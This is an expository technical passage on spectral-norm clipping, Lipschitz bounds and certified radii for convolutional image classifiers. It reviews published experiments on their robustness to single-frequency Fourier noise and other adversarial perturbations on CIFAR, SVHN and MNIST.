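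Treating a convolution and the normalisation after it as a single linear map, and limiting the norm of that map, closes the loophole. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute their bounds this way. During training, the variance used in the normalisation depends on the current batch of images, but they found that using the formula for the trained network still kept the Lipschitz constant low.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee about labels

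A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

Say the vector of logits, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. A perturbation δ then moves this vector by at most L‖δ‖. The shortest move that closes a gap between two scores lowers the leader and raises its rival by the same amount a. This move has length √2 × a and narrows the gap by 2a, which is √2 times its length. No perturbation can therefore narrow the gap by more than √2 × L × ‖δ‖, and the label cannot change as long as

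‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 × L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius of the image. With L = 5.96 and a margin of 3, it is about 0.36. It covers perturbations of every shape, including those from attacks not yet invented, and computing it takes one run of the network once L is known. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that the guarantee concerns stability and not correctness, because a network that is confidently wrong about an image will remain wrong everywhere within the certified radius.

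The certificate also limits the fool ratio. An image keeps its label at every frequency if its certified radius exceeds the perturbation's norm, so the fool ratio is at most the share of images whose radius does not exceed that norm.

Multiplying all the logits by ten makes both the margin and L ten times as large but leaves the radius unchanged, so a large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 picture and two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives the picture a margin of 10.2, but the label changes at a distance of only about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives the same picture a margin of only 0.34, which certifies a radius of about 0.24.

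A small L is not enough on its own either, because the margins may shrink with it. Lipschitz-margin training therefore takes both into account. The user picks a target radius r, and at each training step the algorithm estimates L and adds √2 × r × L to the score of every wrong class. The correct class must outscore the others by that much for the network to count as right, so training favours a large margin, a small L or both. The estimate of L includes the normalisation layers and takes about as much computation as one more image in each batch. If r is too large, the network does best by returning the same scores for every image, which makes it perfectly robust but unable to classify anything.

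Tsuzuku and colleagues compared Lipschitz-margin training with ordinary weight decay and two methods that regularise weight matrices, one of which penalises an approximation to each layer's spectral norm. They used wide residual networks on SVHN and a white-box attack that searches for small perturbations. Against perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5, the network with the spectral penalty kept 20.4 per cent accuracy, no better than the 21.0 per cent with weight decay. Lipschitz-margin training kept 55.1 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 98.3 to 96.4 per cent. These results fit the claim that batch normalisation cancels constraints on the weights, but they don't prove it, because Lipschitz-margin training also enlarges margins and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The attack ran for 100 iterations without random restarts, so a more thorough one might have lowered all the accuracies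 under attack.

### How long a Fourier attack is

These certificates limit the ℓ2 norm, so comparing them with SFA means converting the wave's peak into an ℓ2 length.

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the root mean square of a cosine wave is its peak divided by √2. For a peak of 10/255, the ℓ2 length at almost every frequency is therefore

(10/255) × √3072 / √2 ≈ 1.54.

Clipping the pixels to the permitted range can only shorten the perturbation, so 1.54 is an upper limit.

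Tables of certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 commonly use a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. The wave is about eleven times that size, so certified accuracy at 36/255, however high, gives no assurance against it. The radius of 0.24 in the example from Brau and colleagues is also too small, by a factor of more than six.

The radii certified in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* are also too small to cover these waves. On SVHN, the method certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. A change to the architecture raised the median above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86 per cent. SVHN images have the same dimensions as CIFAR images, so a wave with a peak of 10/255 again has a length of up to 1.54, about nineteen times the larger radius. The gap is smaller on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a small network reached a median radius of 1.02. A wave with a peak of 30/255, the size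 Tsuzuku and Sato used on MNIST, has a length of about 2.33 on a 28 × 28 grey image.

A network with L = 1 would need a margin of 2.17 to certify a CIFAR image against the full wave. With the eight-block bound of 5.96, the required margin would be about 13.

Because the attack is a wave, the bound for the first layer can use the gain at (u, v) instead of σ. If that gain were an eleventh of σ, an image with an ordinary certificate of 0.141 would be safe from this particular wave. But the attacker chooses the frequency, and a layer with such a low gain at every frequency would have a lower σ. The argument is also only approximate once clipping has distorted the wave, and it applies only up to the first ReLU, which creates new frequencies. After that, a proof has to use the general limit.

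Layer caps limit how much a perturbation can change the network's output, but the waves in the published attacks are larger than the perturbations that certificates usually cover. A wave without a certificate against it may still fail to fool the network, so only experiments can show how well a capped network withstands waves of this size.

### Why the product overstates the danger

The true Lipschitz constant of a network is usually far below the product of its layers' norms, because a layer's most amplified output rarely lies in the direction that the next layer amplifies most, as with the kernels (1, −1) and (1, 1). A layer with thousands of input directions may have a gain near σ in only a few, and nothing in ordinary training aligns the previous layer's output with those few.

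ReLU adds to the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that computes y = ReLU(1000x), followed by one that computes z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

Biases also affect the network's true Lipschitz constant, although they don't affect any layer's norm. For example, a small network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) with two weight matrices that don't depend on b. Each has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms is always 2. If b is 0, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. If b is 1, the output rises with a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere, so the true constant is 1.

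Some of the looseness comes only from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but can greatly change the product of the norms. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling of a three-layer network trained on MNIST and lowered its product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a much more elaborate method that solves an optimisation problem over matrices, reached 17.88 in nearly five minutes. The gap was modest for this small network, but earlier work cited in their paper reports product bounds for other networks that are too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

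Training against the bound makes it much tighter. On their small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer bound with the steepest slope they could find. The bound was 39.9 times that slope after ordinary training, but only 1.42 times after Lipschitz-margin training. Both ratios could overstate the looseness, because the search may have missed steeper slopes. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation length of 0.97 that an attack needed to change a label on the ordinarily trained network.

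Clipping could have a similar effect because it makes a layer's singular values more nearly equal, so it matters less whether the layers' worst directions line up. If all of a layer's singular values equal the cap, every direction is a worst direction, and a stack of such layers without ReLUs attains the product exactly. For example, the two-pixel matrix with singular values 3 and 1 becomes the identity when clipped at 1. In real networks, the clipped singular values are usually not all equal and there are ReLUs between the layers, so the network may not attain the product.

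### What a very low cap costs

A cap limits the damage from a wave, but it also limits the response that the network needs to tell a cat from a dog, so the lowest cap is not necessarily the best.

Consider a network with an overall Lipschitz constant of 0.01 and two images from different classes at a distance of 10. If the network classifies both correctly with a margin m, the gap between the two classes' scores must change by 2m from one image to the other. It can change by at most √2 × 0.01 × 10, so m cannot exceed 0.07. With ten classes, an image whose correct score leads all nine others by 0.07 has a cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training, of 2.24. A network that gives all classes equal scores has a loss of 2.30. The loss barely distinguishes the two networks during training, even though the first labels both images correctly. An unconstrained final layer could enlarge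 the scores, but it would raise the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

Low caps also slow learning. To adjust the early layers, training sends an error signal backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies the signal by the transpose of its matrix. The transpose has the same singular values, so, as Sedghi and colleagues point out, these values bound how much gradients grow or shrink. With two convolutions capped at 0.01 and no skip connection, the signal at the input of the first is at most a ten-thousandth the size of the signal at the output of the second.

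Kanai and colleagues encountered this problem on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a plain network of two convolutional layers. Accuracy under attack rose as they loosened the cap, and they attribute the poor results at low caps to vanishing gradients. Their ResNet-18 has skip connections that carry the signal past the convolutions, but a low cap still limited how far its training loss fell on CIFAR-10.

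A capped ReLU network cannot represent some functions that its nominal constant would allow. The absolute value |x| never changes faster than x, so its constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the two weight matrices then have norms of √2 each. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope that the cap seems to permit. Brau and colleagues report that an activation function that sorts its inputs instead of zeroing the negative ones avoids this loss. Residual ReLU networks designed to have a constant of 1 also avoid it, and they can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded set of inputs. This approximation theorem covers only networks with a single output, and it is still unknown whether it extends to image classifiers, which have several.

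## Computing the singular values exactly and clipping them

Enforcing a cap on a layer requires finding the layer's singular values and then changing its weights so that none of those values exceeds the threshold. Sedghi and colleagues gave an exact way to compute the singular values and a nearly exact way to clip them. They wanted stable gradients and better accuracy on new images. Others later tested their clipping step against attacks.

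### From the kernel to the singular values

The full matrix of a convolutional layer is usually far too large for a direct singular value decomposition (SVD), the computation that splits a matrix into its singular values and singular vectors. For a 32 × 32 map with 64 channels, the Fourier method needs only 1,024 decompositions of 64 × 64 matrices instead. It has five steps:

1. Extend each of the kernel's c² slices from k × k to n × n by adding zeros.
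2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each extended slice, which gives the slice's response at all n² frequencies.
3. For each frequency (u, v), collect the c² responses in the frequency response matrix P(u, v).
4. Compute the SVD of every P(u, v). Each has c singular values.
5. Pool the results. The layer has cn² singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm.

This takes two lines of code in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. The zeros added in the first step make the transform return a value for every frequency on the grid, without changing what the layer computes.

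The pooled values are those of the full matrix because the layer does not change the frequency of any wave. The full matrix is a c × c grid of blocks, one for each pair of input and output channels, and each block is the doubly block circulant matrix of one slice. All the blocks have the same eigenvectors, the n² waves, whatever their weights. Describing each channel by the strengths of its waves instead of its pixel values therefore makes every block diagonal, with the slice's Fourier transform along the diagonal. The waves, scaled to length 1, are perpendicular, so this change preserves lengths and leaves the singular values unchanged.

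The last step reorders the numbers to list the strengths of all the channels at the first frequency, then at the second, and so on. Reordering preserves lengths too. The matrix now has the matrices P(u, v) along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it acts on each frequency separately, and its singular values are those of all the P(u, v) taken together.

All this assumes circular padding and a stride of 1, so for a layer with zero padding the result is only an approximation.

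### A layer with two channels

A signal of four pixels with two channels is small enough to work through by hand. Let the filter from channel 2 to channel 2 be (1, −1) and the other three filters (1, 1). If moving one pixel to the right multiplies a wave by w, then P(u) has the rows (1 + w, 1 + w) and (1 + w, 1 − w).

| u | w | Rows of P(u) | Singular values | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
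| 0 | 1 | (2, 2) and (2, 0) | 3.24 and 1.24 | 12 |
| 1 | i | (1 + i, 1 + i) and (1 + i, 1 − i) | 2.61 and 1.08 | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 and 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −i | (1 − i, 1 − i) and (1 − i, 1 + i) | 2.61 and 1.08 | 8 |

The layer's spectral norm is 1 + √5, or about 3.24, although each of its four filters has a norm of 2. The layer reaches this norm on a constant signal with strength 1 in the first channel and 0.618 in the second. The output strengths are 3.24 and 2, each about 3.24 times the input strength in the same channel.

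We can check the singular values by adding their squares, because in any matrix the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries. The full matrix here is 8 × 8 and has 32 nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, so the sum should be 32. The squared singular values do add up to 12 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 32.

Frequencies 1 and 3 have the same singular values because the weights are real, which makes P(3) the complex conjugate of P(1), and conjugation doesn't change singular values. Other mirrored pairs of frequencies match for the same reason, so nearly half the decompositions in a large layer are redundant.

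### Clipping as a projection

Clipping at a threshold δ replaces every singular value above δ with δ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. By a standard theorem, which Sedghi and colleagues cite, the result is the closest matrix to the original among all those with a spectral norm of at most δ, where closeness is measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Clipping is therefore a projection onto the set of matrices that meet this cap.

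For a convolution, one can clip the singular values of each P(u, v) separately, rebuild the matrix with its original singular vectors, and apply the inverse Fourier transform to get a new kernel. Each frequency still maps to itself, so the result is still a convolution, but its kernel may be as large as n × n. The response of a small kernel varies slowly with frequency. Clipping flattens the top of a peak and leaves an edge where the flat part begins, which a small kernel usually can't reproduce.

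The kernel (1, 1) on four pixels shows the effect. It stretches the four waves by 2, √2, 0 and √2. Clipping at 1 changes these factors to 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the inverse transform gives the kernel

(0.604, 0.604, −0.104, −0.104).

Clipping has increased the number of weights from two to four. On a 32 × 32 map, it could take a 3 × 3 slice from 9 weights to 1,024, and the layer would lose the small number of weights that makes convolutions useful.

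A second projection therefore sets every weight outside the original k × k window to zero. This gives the closest kernel of the right size, but its largest singular value can exceed the cap again. In the example, the projection removes two small negative weights that had kept the response to a constant signal at 1. The remaining kernel, (0.604, 0.604), amplifies that signal by 1.21.

Repeating the clipping and cutting brings the norm to 1.10, then 1.05, and each further round halves the excess over 1. The kernel approaches (0.5, 0.5), whose norm is exactly 1. A general theorem on alternating projections guarantees that the process converges to a k × k kernel within the cap, though not necessarily the one nearest the original. Dykstra's algorithm, which is more complicated, finds the nearest one.

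Sedghi and colleagues decided that repeating the two projections during training wasn't worth the effort. They found that a single pair often brought the norm close to the target. Training changes the weights slowly, so each pair can continue from where the previous one left off. In their main experiment, they applied one pair every 100 training steps.

The layer's norm may therefore exceed the threshold, both right after clipping and in the training steps before the next clipping. Certifying the finished network requires computing its actual norms and using those in the bound.

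### Clipping compared with rescaling

A simpler way to meet the cap is to divide the whole kernel by σ/δ whenever the largest singular value, σ, exceeds δ. This requires computing only σ, keeps the kernel at k × k and cannot leave the largest singular value above δ. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) does this with δ = 1, using the exact Fourier norm where the transform is computationally feasible and an iterative estimate elsewhere.

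The drawback of division is that it shrinks every singular value, including those that were already small. In the two-channel layer above, clipping at 2 lowers three of the eight singular values, the 3.24 and the two of 2.61, and leaves the other five unchanged until the kernel is cut. Division multiplies all eight by 0.618, so 2 becomes 1.24 and 1.08 becomes 0.67. The layer loses much of its response to inputs that it already amplified by 2 or less, and it still amplifies its worst wave as much relative to the others as before. Batch normalisation can also undo division almost completely, which it can't do with clipping.

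The difference between clipping and dividing can shrink when the kernel has to stay small. Dividing (1, 1) by 2 gives (0.5, 0.5), and repeatedly clipping the kernel and cutting it back to two weights converges to the same result. Two weights are too few to lower the response at one frequency and keep the rest unchanged. A 3 × 3 kernel with many channels has far more freedom, particularly in how it weights the channels.

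In *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. They measured accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 95.52 | 54.22 |
| Clipping at 1 | 95.27 | 53.27 |
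| Clipping at 2 | 95.99 | 55.77 |
| Division | 95.17 | 53.39 |

Clipping at 2 did best on both measures, but clipping at 1 was no better than division under attack, so the threshold seems to matter as much as the method. The comparison is also confounded, because the division method rescaled the fully connected and batch normalisation layers as well and acted after every training step, while clipping acted only on convolutions and only every 100 steps. The unprotected network kept 54 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, so the perturbations must have been very small, and gains of one or two points against them are little evidence of gains against larger ones. Clipping took 6.2 minutes for one pass over the network, compared with 0.6 seconds for division.

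On VGG-19, which has no skip connections, Senderovich and colleagues clipped the singular values at 0.5 and found that clipping beat division in almost every comparison. Every robustness measure improved over ordinary training, and by more than it had for the residual network. They suggest that a residual network is less sensitive to the norms of its convolutions because the convolutions only add corrections to a signal that the skip connections carry through anyway.

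### The first results on CIFAR-10

Sedghi and colleagues tested whether clipping improves accuracy on unperturbed images. They trained a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 3.0. Test error was 6.2 per cent without clipping, 5.3 per cent with a threshold of 0.5, and 5.5 per cent with a threshold of 1.0. Thresholds of 2.5 and 3.0 made little difference, as one would expect, because the layers of the unconstrained network had norms between 2.5 and 2.8.

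A threshold of 0.1 gave an error of 6.7 per cent, which they found surprising. This threshold cuts the largest singular value of each layer by a factor of at least 25, yet the network did almost as well as the unconstrained one. Batch normalisation probably explains much of this.

To see how clipping and batch normalisation interact, they also trained networks without batch normalisation, trying 150 combinations of threshold, learning rate, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Clipping improved the best result and made the outcome depend less on the other settings. Clipping also did better in a similar search with batch normalisation, which suggests that the two methods have partly different effects.

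Accuracy alone doesn't show that the exact singular values were needed. In another test they reshaped the kernel into an ordinary matrix, with one dimension for output channels and the other for everything else, and clipped that matrix's singular values, which can be quite different from the layer's. With the best threshold, 0.2, the network reached the same accuracy as with exact clipping.

They did not attack any of these networks, and they mention adversarial robustness only as a benefit that earlier researchers had discussed.

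### Clipping other kinds of layer

Senderovich and colleagues extended the exact formula to strides larger than 1, still with circular padding. When the stride s divides n, each group of s² frequencies that become indistinguishable on the coarser output grid shares one larger matrix. They then clip the singular values and cut the kernel back to its original size, as before.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, avoid the Fourier transform. Their method, FastClip, works with any padding and stride because it uses only the layer's outputs and gradients. It keeps an estimate of the largest singular value σ and of the input v that the layer stretches by that factor. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the layer's response to v is δ/σ times what it was. Only the existing weights change, so the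 kernel stays k × k and does not have to be truncated.

For a fully connected layer, one gradient step of size 1 clips the largest singular value exactly and leaves the others unchanged. In practice, convolutions need a smaller step. With the kernel (1, 1), for example, each weight affects all four outputs, so a full step towards a norm of 1 overshoots to (0, 0), and the next full step returns to (1, 1). A half step reaches the target norm at (0.5, 0.5). During training, FastClip runs every 100 steps and lowers one singular value per layer each time.

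FastClip was tested in a small network with one convolutional layer, trained on MNIST with a target norm of 1. The tests covered four combinations of kernel size, padding and stride, and the true norm was measured after each pass through the training data. Of the methods compared, only FastClip held the norm at the target in all four combinations.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also argue that computing a whole new spectrum and then looking for a convolution to match it "cannot be correct and effective", because a layer with circular padding cannot have an arbitrary spectrum. They prove this for layers with one input or one output channel, where all but at most two of the singular values come in equal pairs. Each pair comes from two mirror-partner frequencies, like 1 and 3 in the two-channel example. The limit of two applies to one-dimensional signals. On an image grid with an even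 side, up to four values can be unpaired, because four waves are their own partners. A simpler case they give is a 1 × 1 kernel with a single channel, which multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal.

Clipping itself preserves both restrictions. It changes equal singular values by the same amount, so paired values stay equal. A 1 × 1 kernel has the same matrix P(u, v) at every frequency, so it stays 1 × 1 after clipping and meets the cap exactly. The problem is with kernels larger than 1 × 1 but smaller than the map. Clipping gave (1, 1) the stretch factors 1, 1, 0 and 1, and no kernel with two weights has that spectrum. The two unpaired factors would have to be 1 and 0, which forces both weights to have magnitude 0.5 and makes the paired factors 0.71 instead of 1. One round of clipping and cutting can therefore leave the kernel above the cap, as they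 say, but repeated rounds still lead to a kernel that meets it.

They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every convolutional and fully connected layer constrained to a norm of 1, and attacked it using PGD with a limit of 0.02, about 5/255. The table shows mean accuracy (%) on clean images and then under attack.

| Method | With batch normalisation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 94.8 / 22.2 | not reported |
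| FastClip | 95.3 / 24.5 | 92.1 / 41.4 |
| Fourier clipping, as in Senderovich and colleagues | 94.2 / 21.7 | 68.3 / 39.8 |
| Division by the norm of the reshaped kernel | 94.8 / 23.5 | 88.8 / 35.2 |
| Division by an iterative estimate of σ | 90.0 / 16.1 | 19.8 / 14.7 |

With batch normalisation, the best method added about two points of robustness. Without it, the clipped networks withstood the attack much better, but the table lacks an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from clipping. The network that was divided by an iterative estimate lost nearly all its accuracy without batch normalisation, which is consistent with the concern that rescaling shrinks too much. The reshaped kernel's norm approximates σ poorly, so the network in the fourth row may have kept its accuracy partly by exceeding the cap.

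Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that batch normalisation counteracted the cap. In a small network trained on MNIST, clipping the convolution more tightly increased the norm of the batch normalisation layer that followed it, so the norm of the two together fell only slightly.

FastClip can also treat a convolution and its batch normalisation as a single linear map and clip them together. On ResNet-18, this version reached 94.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and 25.0 per cent under PGD, while clipping the two layers separately gave 90.6 and 26.0 per cent. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, also white-box, separate clipping was clearly more robust, with 41.5 per cent accuracy against 33.8.

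### Clipping without a decomposition

Later papers clip the singular values of ordinary weight matrices, which need no second projection because they have no kernel size to preserve. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) defines a two-sided version that also raises singular values below a lower limit. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) clips the singular values after each update and replaces the SVD with Newton–Schulz iterations, which push singular values towards 1 through repeated matrix multiplication.

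Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*, apply Newton–Schulz iterations to the weight updates of a convolutional layer, aiming to make all the singular values of each update equal to 1. Kernel size is again a problem, because each iteration convolves the kernel with itself and its transpose. A 3 × 3 kernel grows to 7 × 7, and they crop it back before the next iteration. More iterations brought the singular values closer to 1, so alternating a spectral step with a crop works here too. But this did not improve training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the cruder method of reshaping the kernel into a matrix gave comparable accuracy, much as Sedghi and colleagues had found when they clipped reshaped kernels.

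## How constrained networks fare against single-frequency noise

Clipping the singular values of each convolution helps some networks withstand single-frequency noise. Kanai and colleagues, who first tested this spectral norm constraint (SNC) against the Single Fourier Attack (SFA), found that it made networks much more robust on small colour photographs but lowered their accuracy on clean images by 5 to 9 percentage points. On handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers, SNC was not clearly better than simpler methods. An attacker who could compute the network's gradients still defeated SNC on all five datasets.

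### The experiment

In the experiment, Kanai and colleagues compared four ways of constraining the convolutions' weights. For SNC, they clipped each layer's singular values once every 100 training steps, using the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues. The other three methods add a penalty to the training loss. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values, and Absum, which Kanai and colleagues proposed, penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights. They tried SNC thresholds of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, and nine strengths of each penalty, from 10⁻⁷ to 10.

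The experiments used ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a much smaller network with two convolutional layers (5 × 5 kernels, with 10 and 20 output channels) and two fully connected layers.

The attack tried every pair (u, v): 1,024 for a colour picture and 784 for a grey one. A pair and its mirror partner give the same frequency, but SFA places their waves a quarter of a cycle apart, so the attack tried nearly every frequency at two phases. The wave peaked at 10/255 on the colour datasets and at 80/255 on the two grey ones, for which Tsuzuku and Sato had used 30/255.

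For each network, the table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over all noise frequencies, at the worst frequency, and on clean images. The average is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks a frequency at random, and the worst case is the accuracy against one who tries them all and picks the most damaging.

| Dataset | SNC | Absum | Weight decay | L1 | No regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
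| MNIST | 98.55 / 91.79 / 99.10 | 98.64 / 94.76 / 99.14 | 98.59 / 86.84 / 99.10 | 98.48 / 78.01 / 99.18 | 98.44 / 80.53 / 99.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.60 / 55.36 / 87.50 | 83.11 / 60.12 / 88.46 | 83.09 / 47.57 / 86.99 | 82.49 / 58.38 / 87.05 | 72.75 / 42.92 / 89.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.57 / 73.99 / 88.37 | 79.05 / 53.90 / 89.69 | 69.09 / 11.44 / 94.73 | 66.44 / 15.64 / 93.41 | 66.64 / 11.74 / 93.53 |
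| CIFAR-100 | 60.42 / 45.05 / 62.76 | 48.69 / 16.32 / 68.72 | 42.97 / 5.23 / 67.05 | 38.99 / 9.84 / 71.68 | 39.52 / 8.89 / 71.93 |
| SVHN | 93.20 / 62.90 / 95.42 | 93.34 / 73.69 / 95.93 | 91.74 / 60.36 / 96.37 | 91.14 / 57.52 / 96.20 | 90.72 / 58.48 / 96.17 |

### Gains and costs on CIFAR

On CIFAR-10, the worst single-frequency noise reduces the unregularised network's accuracy to 11.74 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The network with SNC still gets 73.99 per cent right. Weight decay doesn't help at all, and L1 regularisation hardly helps. On CIFAR-100, SNC's worst-case accuracy is 45.05 per cent, nearly three times that of Absum, the next best method.

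Kanai and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they don't measure how much the results vary between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 percentage points, but it could explain many of the smaller differences in the table.

The size of the CIFAR gain also suggests that clipping keeps much of its effect in networks with batch normalisation, even when the normalisation is unconstrained.

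SNC raises the error on clean images from 6.5 to 11.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 28.1 to 37.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. Whether SNC is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. By the figures in the table, the network with SNC classifies more images correctly than the unregularised one if more than about 8 per cent of images on CIFAR-10, or about 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, carry whichever wave is worst for the network in use.

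This loss of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the results of Sedghi and colleagues, who found that the same threshold lowered a residual network's test error on CIFAR-10. The two networks differ in depth, but that doesn't obviously explain why clipping had opposite effects on them. Even with the best threshold for clean accuracy, Kanai and colleagues' network reached 93.51 per cent, no better than the unregularised network.

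### The other three datasets

Absum had the highest accuracy at the worst frequency on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. SNC came second on MNIST and SVHN, and third on Fashion-MNIST, behind L1 regularisation. SNC was clearly more robust to SFA than weight decay and L1 regularisation only on the two CIFAR datasets, although Kanai and colleagues write that both Absum and SNC are more robust than those methods.

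The SVHN result may reflect which frequencies the networks are sensitive to. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using single-frequency perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, but the SVHN network was sensitive mainly to low ones. If SNC mostly protects against high frequencies, as other results from Kanai and colleagues suggest, it would help less on SVHN.

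Badly trained networks can also distort such comparisons on SVHN. About 20 per cent of its images show the digit 1, and some of these networks classified every image as a 1. Such a network has an accuracy of about 20 per cent under any attack, which can be higher than a working network's accuracy. Kanai and colleagues left these networks out of their tables.

### Choosing the threshold

For each method, Kanai and colleagues reported the setting with the highest average accuracy under SFA. The chosen SNC thresholds were 10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on SVHN.

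With ResNet-18, loosening the cap raised accuracy at the most harmless frequency, but past a certain point it lowered accuracy at the worst one. This would be expected if a looser cap lets the network fit its data better but also lets its strongest frequency responses grow. A defender therefore has to decide how much accuracy on easy inputs to give up for protection against the worst frequency.

A cap of 10 may be too loose to have any effect. Sedghi and colleagues measured norms between 2.5 and 2.8 in the unconstrained layers of a different network. If the layers of the small MNIST network also stayed below 10, SNC was inactive, and its apparent gain at the worst frequency, from 80.53 to 91.79 per cent, was only the difference between two training runs. Kanai and colleagues do not report the norms of their unconstrained layers, so this remains possible.

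Selecting by average accuracy also hurts some methods more than others. In a second comparison, Kanai and colleagues chose each method's setting by its accuracy at the worst frequency instead:

| Dataset | SNC | Absum | Weight decay | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.79 | 95.25 | 94.65 | 91.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.36 | 60.12 | 53.25 | 58.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.99 | 53.90 | 20.80 | 29.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.58 | 19.94 | 10.67 | 12.31 |
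| SVHN | 70.66 | 74.83 | 70.77 | 60.70 |

SNC keeps its large lead on the CIFAR datasets, but ordinary weight decay now beats it on MNIST and matches it on SVHN. The penalties may have benefited slightly from a choice of nine settings, compared with five for SNC.

In both comparisons, the selection was based on accuracy on test images under the same attack shown in the tables. This inflates every method's results somewhat, and a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not tune a network this way. The range of thresholds was also coarse, with nothing between 1 and 10, and Senderovich and colleagues later got their best results on a wide residual network by clipping at 2.

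The printed thresholds are not entirely consistent either. SNC's threshold is listed as 10 on MNIST and 0.1 on SVHN for the SFA test, but as 1.0 on both for a further test with another attack. The CIFAR thresholds agree, and the settings of the three penalties match on every dataset. Either one of the tables contains misprints or the two tests used different networks.

### The shift towards low frequencies

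Kanai and colleagues also tested the effect of removing an image's finest detail. Their filter removes every frequency more than half the image width from the centre of the spectrum. On a 32 × 32 image, it keeps nearly four-fifths of the frequencies and removes only the finest diagonal patterns.

The unregularised CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.53 per cent on clean images to 47.46 per cent on filtered ones, while the accuracy of the network with SNC fell only from 88.37 to 82.11 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the SNC network lost less than two percentage points and the unregularised network lost 40. The filter had little effect on any network on MNIST, and the choice of method made little difference on Fashion-MNIST.

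On SVHN, removing fine detail cut accuracy to 11.13 per cent without regularisation and 18.75 per cent with SNC, both worse than always answering 1. Absum kept 52.95 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2021 single-wave test, which found SVHN networks insensitive to high-frequency noise. A network that depends so heavily on fine patterns should also suffer when noise disturbs them, although removing detail is not the same as adding noise.

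The opposite filter keeps only the fine diagonal detail, which people can hardly interpret. The unregularised network classified 28.19 per cent of such CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the network with SNC only 12.93 per cent, close to chance. SNC seems to have made the network insensitive to detail that carries some real information, which may partly explain its lower clean accuracy.

An attacker can adapt to this shift. Kanai and colleagues computed white-box PGD perturbations for each CIFAR-10 network and took their Fourier transforms. Against the networks with weight decay and L1 regularisation, the perturbations were strongest at high frequencies. Against the network with SNC, they were heavily concentrated at low frequencies, and against the network with Absum, they were not clearly concentrated at any frequency.

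These spectra don't show that SNC makes a network more fragile at low frequencies than it would be without SNC. Kanai and colleagues rescaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the spectra show only how the strength of an attack on one network is divided among frequencies. The sensitivity measure of Krishnamachari and colleagues has the same limitation, because it records the share of a gradient's power in each frequency band and not the total amount. A network can become safer at every frequency and still have a larger share of its remaining weakness at low frequencies.

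SNC favours low frequencies even though its cap is the same for every frequency, probably because photographs usually contain strong coarse patterns and faint fine ones. An unconstrained network can amplify a faint pattern until it affects the label, but under a tight cap the network has to rely more on patterns that are already strong.

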